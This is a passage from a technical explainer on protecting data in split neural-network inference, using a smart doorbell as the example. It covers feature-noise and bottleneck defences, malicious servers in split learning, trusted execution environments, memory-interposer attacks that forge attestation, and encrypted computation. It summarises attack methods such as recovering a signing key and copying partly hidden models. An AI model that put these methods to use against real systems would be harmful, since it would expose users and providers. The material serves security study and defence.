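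The table shows the accuracy of a split ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 10. Without noise, its accuracy was 93.08%, and guessing would score 10%.

| Cut | Noise only | Noise and compressed features | Also trained to need less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 9.86% | 10.49% | 13.57% |
| Middle | 17.75% | 85.00% | 86.93% |
| Late | 91.33% | 92.57% | 90.24% |

At the early cut, no version of the defence left a usable model. Compression made the middle cut practical, though accuracy fell by about eight percentage points. At the late cut, the defence reduced accuracy only slightly, but the attack had failed there even without strong noise.

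The limit also applies to only one transmission. Fisher information adds up over independent measurements, so if a visitor stands still for 100 frames and the doorbell adds new noise to each, the limit falls from 10 to 0.1. The doorbell would need to add much more noise or send fewer frames.

An attacker can also adapt to noise by training on noisy features. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Breakable Is Privacy*, compare this to training a network to clean up noisy photographs. They say noise defences typically reduce accuracy by about 10% and are less effective against such attackers. *SpliTEE* (2026), which protects prompts with differentially private noise and trusted hardware, includes this kind of attacker in its tests.

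### Bottlenecks and information filters

A bottleneck forces the features through a narrow layer, so the encoder has to discard part of the image. Xia and colleagues relate the remaining risk to conditional entropy, H(x|z), which measures how uncertain the input x remains once the attacker knows the features z. For an image with d values, they prove that the lowest mean squared error any attacker can achieve satisfies:

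error ≥ (1/(2πe)) · exp(2H(x|z)/d)

If H(x|z) rises by ln 2 per input value, the limit quadruples. Unlike the Fisher information limit, this one applies to attackers who have prior knowledge of the inputs.

H(x|z) depends on the entropy of all possible images, which nobody can calculate, so Xia and colleagues replace that entropy with a constant. They also assume that the features follow a mixture of Gaussian distributions. Their measure can therefore show that one encoder is probably safer than another, but it cannot give a doorbell owner a guaranteed minimum error.

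They use the measure in training to reward encoders that leave more uncertainty about the input. This method, conditional entropy maximisation (CEM), can be added to other defences. The table shows results for face recognition, with errors on new photographs.

| Defence | Accuracy | Reconstruction error without CEM | Accuracy with CEM | Reconstruction error with CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.69% | 0.0011 | – | – |
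| Bottleneck | 85.12% | 0.0025 | 85.00% | 0.0035 |
| PATROL, adversarial training with extra layers | 79.18% | 0.0118 | 79.88% | 0.0185 |
| Noise and adversarial training | 80.14% | 0.0155 | 80.33% | 0.0211 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the strongest defence raised the typical pixel error from about 3% of the brightness range to about 15% and lowered accuracy by six percentage points. The attackers had adapted to the defence by training new inverse networks with full access to each protected model and its training data. A face may still be recognisable despite the larger pixel error. Hoefler and colleagues identified people from reconstructions that had lost fine detail.

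In these defences, adversarial training means training the encoder against a simulated attacker rather than on adversarial examples. The attacker tries to recover the image or a sensitive attribute from the features, and the encoder learns to make it fail while keeping the main task accurate. The defence's success depends on how good the simulated attacker is.

When Song and Shmatikov tested this method on the gender classifier, it reduced a new attacker's accuracy at predicting race from 62.18% to 53.28% and barely changed gender accuracy. They then trained a network to convert the protected features back into something like unprotected ones, and the attacker's accuracy rose to 59.38%. On a task that predicted the age of Twitter users, the defence reduced accuracy on age from 76.22% to 57.97%, but it reduced an attacker's accuracy at identifying the author only from 38.46% to 34.27%.

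This approach also requires developers to list the attributes they want to hide and to have training data for them. A doorbell maker that trained its encoder to hide race might still expose age or identity.

Higgins and colleagues add a filter to a trained model, so the developer does not have to retrain it. They find the parts of an image that an attacker's classifier relies on, blur them, and train a small network to convert ordinary features into features of the blurred image. In some settings, performance fell by about 4% on the main task and by more than 20% for the attacker. A doorbell with a shared encoder could apply such a filter when the only task is reading a parcel label. The filter would have to run on the doorbell and would help only if the face and the label were in different parts of the frame.

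The SiftFunnel defence gives the device a funnel-shaped encoder and trains it to reduce the correlation between the features and the image. The server has extra layers to restore the details its task needs. Liu and colleagues report an average accuracy loss of 3%, a reconstruction error about 30% higher than with the best earlier defence, and an almost twentyfold reduction in the burden on the device. Privacy and a light computing load therefore do not always conflict if the developer can redesign the encoder instead of just moving the cut.

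Newer attacks can weaken defences that once looked effective. Qiu and colleagues tested their attack against three defences at the shallow cut, where it reached 33.1 dB on an unprotected model. NoPeek, which trains features to be less informative about the image, reduced this to 22.4 dB, while DISCO and Siamese Defense reduced it only to 31.2 and 29.1 dB. Computing on encrypted features would hide them from the server altogether, but would require much more processing.

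### Attackers who interfere

Most of these attacks assume that the server follows the rules and only tries to learn from what it receives. An attacker between the doorbell and the server could change the features on the way. This attacker has more freedom than one who alters an image, because the changed features do not have to correspond to anything the camera could film. The attacker could also record the features of an empty porch and resend them while a burglar is at the door. If the server's heads share one set of features, a single change can affect every head.

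Authenticated encryption, such as TLS, prevents both attacks if the device's keys are safe, because the server rejects altered or repeated messages. The survey of AI on microcontrollers found that the smallest devices may struggle to run this encryption. A malicious server doesn't need to alter features, because it can return a false answer.

A server has more power in split learning, where the device and the server train the model together. The device sends its features, and the server returns the gradient of the loss with respect to them, which the device uses to update its encoder. The device cannot easily check that this gradient comes from the agreed task, so a malicious server can send gradients from a different loss that trains the encoder to produce features from which the server can reconstruct the input. Fan and colleagues cite attacks that use such gradients, others that train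 inverse networks, and some that combine the two.

Keeping the labels on the device does not always protect them either. In some versions of split learning, the device runs the last layers and sends gradients to the server. Maeng and colleagues note that attackers can reconstruct labels from these gradients. A doorbell maker can avoid malicious gradients by training the encoder in advance and freezing it, as in Ladon. The server can then no longer change what the encoder sends, but it can still try to reconstruct the input from the features it receives.

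## Trusted hardware and encrypted computation

Two methods can hide a doorbell's data from the owner of the server that processes it. Trusted hardware blocks outside access to the decrypted data while the processor works on it. With encrypted computation, the doorbell sends encrypted numbers that the server can calculate with but cannot read. Trusted hardware is fast enough for large language models, but users have to trust its manufacturer. Encrypted computation doesn't require that trust, but it is still far too slow for a doorbell.

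### How a trusted execution environment works

Suppose the doorbell maker rents a cloud server and runs its face recogniser there in a trusted execution environment (TEE), also called an enclave:

1. The processor reserves memory for the recogniser and keeps all other programs out of it, including the hypervisor, which the cloud company uses to manage its customers' virtual machines.
2. The processor encrypts everything the recogniser writes to the memory chips.
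3. As the recogniser loads, the processor calculates a short fingerprint of its code, called a measurement.
4. The recogniser creates a pair of keys. The processor puts the public key and the measurement in a report and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for.
5. The doorbell checks the signature, compares the measurement with the one it expects, and encrypts the video frame for the public key in the report.

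The last three steps are called remote attestation. They assure the sender that only a genuine enclave running the expected software can decrypt the data, according to *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), a review of Google's system by the security company NCC Group.

A valid attestation, like a valid signature on an update, does not show that the code is harmless. The model also gives the same answers inside trusted hardware, so adversarial images, prompt injections and copying the model through queries work just as well.

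In the cloud, a TEE protects the household's data from the company that operates the server, while on a doorbell it protects the maker's model from the household. Protecting the model is harder in one respect, because the attacker owns the hardware.

### Graphics processors

A CPU's TEE does not cover a GPU, which has its own memory. In NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, the GPU produces its own attestation report, and the CPU and GPU encrypt the data they exchange.

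*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found that turning on the GPU's confidential computing mode slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%, and large models with long texts hardly at all. The GPU still calculates at almost full speed, and most of the delay comes from moving data between the CPU and the GPU.

Google uses its own AI chips, called TPUs. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that Google's first confidential TPU, announced in November 2026, relies on AMD processors as hosts.

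### Apple's and Google's private clouds

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests that are too demanding for a phone. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the servers use Apple's own chips, delete each request after answering it, and have no remote login that would let staff look inside. Apple records the measurement of all the software in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed, and publishes the software itself so researchers can inspect it. A phone encrypts its request only for servers whose measurements appear in the log.

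Apple assumes that a skilled attacker might still break into one server, so it tries to prevent anyone from routing a particular person's requests to it. A relay run by another company hides the phone's IP address, and a single-use credential shows that the request is valid without identifying the user. The phone encrypts each request so that only a few servers can decrypt it. If 20 of 1,000 servers could decrypt each request, and the system chose them evenly, one compromised server could decrypt about 2% of requests, and the attacker could not choose whose.

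In 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors with TDX, Intel's technology for protecting whole virtual machines. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a permanent record of all the hardware used. For components that could leak user data, attestation depends on at least two independent vendors, so a forged Intel report alone should not be enough to pass. Apple said it would phase in all the protections during a summer preview.

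Google's equivalent, Private AI Compute, runs ordinary server software in AMD enclaves and Gemini models on specially secured TPUs. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) also describes an outside relay and anonymous tokens. The main difference from Apple's system is who checks the attestation. An Apple device itself compares the measurement with a public log. In Google's first release, the phone relies on a key that a server can use only after Google's own systems have checked the server's attestation. Google published fingerprints of the software but planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence later.

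Anderson and colleagues spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's system. They concluded that it protects users well from a rogue employee but not from Google as a whole, which could authorise a modified server that copies user data. They consider this unavoidable for a company that designs the hardware. They also found that, under particular conditions, timing differences in the relay might reveal who sent a request. Google replied that traffic from many simultaneous users makes this difficult. The review did not cover the AMD technology that the enclaves depend on.

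### Attacks on encrypted memory

In 2025 researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket. All three assume an attacker who can open the server and also controls its software, as a dishonest cloud operator would.

Two of the attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, only observe memory traffic. Intel's and AMD's server chips encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. An attacker who knows some of the data can build a dictionary of encrypted values and recognise them later.

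Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, describe how they used this to steal the key that signs attestation reports. Each signature uses a new secret number k. The software processes k a few bits at a time by looking up values in a table, and the interposer revealed which values it used. Anyone who knows k can calculate the private key d from the signature (r, s) and the fingerprint z of the signed message:

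d = (s·k − z) / r

The division is modulo a large public number. One signature was enough to recover the key, and with it the researchers could sign reports for programs running with no protection. They also passed NVIDIA's check by presenting a GPU report from another computer.

Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

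Battering RAM, the third attack, changes what the processor reads. Its interposer points two addresses to the same place in memory, so the attacker can reach protected data through the second address. KU Leuven says the device cost less than 50 euros. It works only with DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail works with the newer DDR5.

The vendors consider these attacks out of scope. Intel (2025) said its memory encryption was never meant to stop someone with physical access from altering or replaying data. It recommended an optional integrity mode as extra protection against Battering RAM. Intel kept the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel cannot change the encryption of existing processors through an update. An earlier version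 of the encryption, for personal computers, did not have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, while server chips can protect up to a terabyte.

### What changed in 2026

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presented an interposer, whose parts cost $159, that can tamper with DDR5 memory. Someone with access to the server can install it in minutes, after which the attack needs only software.

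The device makes the memory module drop a write. Suppose an address holds an encrypted 5 and the processor replaces it with a 7. If the module drops that write, the processor later reads the old 5. Because the 5 still decrypts correctly, the processor cannot detect that it is out of date.

On Intel TDX, page tables determine which memory a virtual machine can use, and trusted firmware fills each new table with empty entries. The researchers dropped those writes, which left their own prepared entries in place and gave them access to any address. They could then read a victim's memory. They could also replace their own virtual machine's measurement with that of a trusted one, and the processor signed the false report. Intel's optional integrity mode prevents them from reading other customers' memory but not from forging the measurement.

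Other recent attacks on AMD's technology need no interposer. *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious hypervisor can redirect the security processor's reads and writes while that processor sets up memory protection. The setup appears to succeed, but parts of the protection are missing, so the hypervisor can read protected memory or forge attestation reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) explains how to extract the secret that an older AMD server chip uses to derive its attestation keys. *SKYFALL*, a processor flaw, also exposes data from protected virtual machines. These attacks matter more for large clouds than interposers do, because one dishonest administrator could attack many servers without entering the building. The vendors' argument about physical access also does not apply to them.

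Some services have responded by checking where a server is. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes verifying which organisation manages a machine, since a guarded data centre is harder to enter than a private workshop. This would exclude a hobbyist with a stolen attestation key. But users would again have to trust the cloud company, and TEEs were supposed to make that trust unnecessary. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that technicians, suppliers and governments can also reach the hardware.

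Checking the location is difficult. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden, which found that an attacker can show a client the attestation of a legitimate server while diverting the connection to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp.

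Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will drop SGX, its older enclave design, and concentrate on TDX, with support for existing SGX machines lasting into the early 2030s. DDRop works on both SGX and TDX.

### Hiding part of a model on a device

On phones and doorbells, a model may be too large to fit in the trusted execution environment (TEE). The image classifier VGG16 has about 134 million parameters, which take up more than 500 megabytes at four bytes each. If a doorbell's TEE has 32 megabytes, it can hold about 6% of them at a time. A TEE on a small device also usually cannot use the graphics processor. Developers therefore often put a few of the model's layers in the TEE and leave the rest outside.

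An attacker can use the exposed layers to work out the hidden ones. Suppose the TEE holds only the final linear layer of the face recogniser, which multiplies a representation of 1,024 numbers by secret weights. The attacker can run the exposed encoder to calculate the representation of any photograph. If the recogniser returns its scores, the attacker can then solve for all the weights using 1,025 suitable photographs. Putting only the three heads of a multi-task model in the TEE would also leave the shared encoder open to copying.

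Hiding the middle layers has a different weakness, because most developers fine-tune a public model and change it only slightly. An attacker can replace the hidden layers with the matching public ones, then train the combined model on the device's outputs.

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, tested the published ways of dividing a model and found that attackers could still copy models and tell which records were used in training. The best place to divide the model also varied with the model and the data, so no simple rule would have been safe. Their alternative, TEESlice, separates the model before training. The public model stays unchanged outside the TEE, and the developer trains small private additions that are kept inside, so the exposed part contains only what an attacker could already download. They report the same protection as keeping the whole model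 in the TEE, no loss of accuracy, and less than a tenth of the overhead of earlier methods.

Language models are too large to run easily inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), so some designs scramble the weights, let the graphics processor calculate with the scrambled version, and use the TEE to reverse the effect on the results. *Game of Arrows* (2025) shows why shuffling and scaling the weights are not enough. Suppose a public model contains the weights (3, 4), fine-tuning changes them to (3.1, 4), and scrambling multiplies them by 7 to give (21.7, 28). Scaling does not change a vector's direction, so the result still points in almost the same direction as (3, 4). An attacker can use this similarity to match each scrambled group of weights to its public original and undo the scrambling. The paper's fix also mixes the directions, which makes matching much harder.

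The TEE also has to hide the data it sends to the graphics processor. It can add random noise r to an input x, let the graphics processor multiply the sum by a weight matrix W, and subtract W·r from the result:

W(x + r) − W·r = W·x

Calculating W·r each time would take the TEE as long as calculating W·x, so designers prepare it in advance. If they reuse the noise, an attacker can cancel it by subtracting one message from another, since (x₁ + r) − (x₂ + r) = x₁ − x₂. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes attacks on language-model systems that reuse secret values in this way. Using new noise every time fixes the problem but loses much of the design's speed advantage.

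### Calculating with encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with data it cannot read. Suppose the doorbell wants a server to add 7 and 5, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100, as a clock does at 12. The doorbell adds a secret random number to each, 40 to the first and 81 to the second, and sends 47 and 86. The server adds them and gets 133, which wraps to 33. The doorbell subtracts 121, the sum of its secret numbers, and gets −88, which wraps to 12.

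In this toy version, the doorbell has to repeat the server's addition on its own secrets, so using the server saves it no work. Real schemes let the doorbell decrypt the result of a long calculation with one fixed key. They also support multiplication, which neural networks need.

Secure multi-party computation instead splits the data between several servers. Suppose the doorbell's data are the numbers 7 and 5, and the servers must add them, keeping only the last two digits of any sum. The doorbell splits 7 into 47 and 60, which add up to 107, and 5 into 86 and 19, which add up to 105. One server receives 47 and 86 and adds them to get 33, while the other receives 60 and 19 and gets 79. These two results add up to 112, which becomes 12, the sum of 7 and 5. Neither server learns anything about the inputs unless they cooperate. The servers can add without communicating, but they must communicate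 to multiply, and a large model needs billions of multiplications.

In 2023, Dong, Lu and colleagues reported in *PUMA* that three servers could run the language model LLaMA-7B this way, taking about five minutes per token. At that speed, a 200-token reply would have taken almost 17 hours. In 2025, Anderson and colleagues still considered both techniques impractical for modern AI.

### An encrypted image classifier

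*Latency-Optimal Adaptive Split Inference for Privacy-Preserving Cloud-Edge-End Collaboration*, published in August 2026, reports how long inference takes with homomorphic encryption. A Raspberry Pi runs the first four convolutional layers of a modified VGG16 without encryption, then encrypts the resulting features. A nearby "edge" server runs the next layer on the encrypted features, and a larger cloud server runs the rest. Only the Pi can decrypt the answer. The table gives the average seconds per image on CIFAR-10.

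| Step | Everything in the cloud (estimated) | Divided between three machines |
|---|---|---|
| First layers on the Pi | – | 0.7 |
| Encryption | 5.9 | 16.6 |
| Edge server | – | 214.5 |
| Cloud server | 13,350.9 | 800.3 |
| Sending data (calculated) | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Decryption | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 13,357.3 | 1,033.3 |

The division reduced the average time per image from 3.7 hours to 17 minutes when 224 images were processed together. With the division, the whole batch took 64 hours. Each group of four images ran on a single processor core, so one image on its own would still have taken about two days in this setup. The paper describes the system as a prototype for batch work, not for immediate decisions.

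The encryption scheme, CKKS, can add and multiply but not compare numbers, so it cannot calculate ReLU. Replacing ReLU with (αz)² + z lowered accuracy from 93.40% to 88.53%. Encryption did not reduce accuracy further. The design assumes that both servers follow the instructions, since encryption alone would not reveal a false answer.

The Pi did about 30% of the network's arithmetic in 0.7 seconds. At that speed, it could have run the whole network unencrypted in a little over two seconds without sending the servers any data. For a network of this size, encryption makes sense only if the provider also wants to hide the model from the device's owner. The design exposes at most 0.3% of the parameters to the owner.

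Encryption makes a shared encoder more attractive. The last three layers, which correspond to a head, took 8.5 of the 800 seconds spent in the cloud. Adding two more heads of that size would add about 17 seconds per image, while running three separate networks would triple the total to more than 50 minutes.

CKKS relies on the difficulty of problems about structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026, Anthropic published a faster quantum algorithm for some of these problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, found that the algorithm does not break the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, though the group expects the attack to improve. CKKS uses different settings from those standards, so the finding does not settle whether it is safe. The August design's stated security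 level covers only attacks by classical computers, so even before the new algorithm it did not guarantee any particular level of protection against quantum computers.
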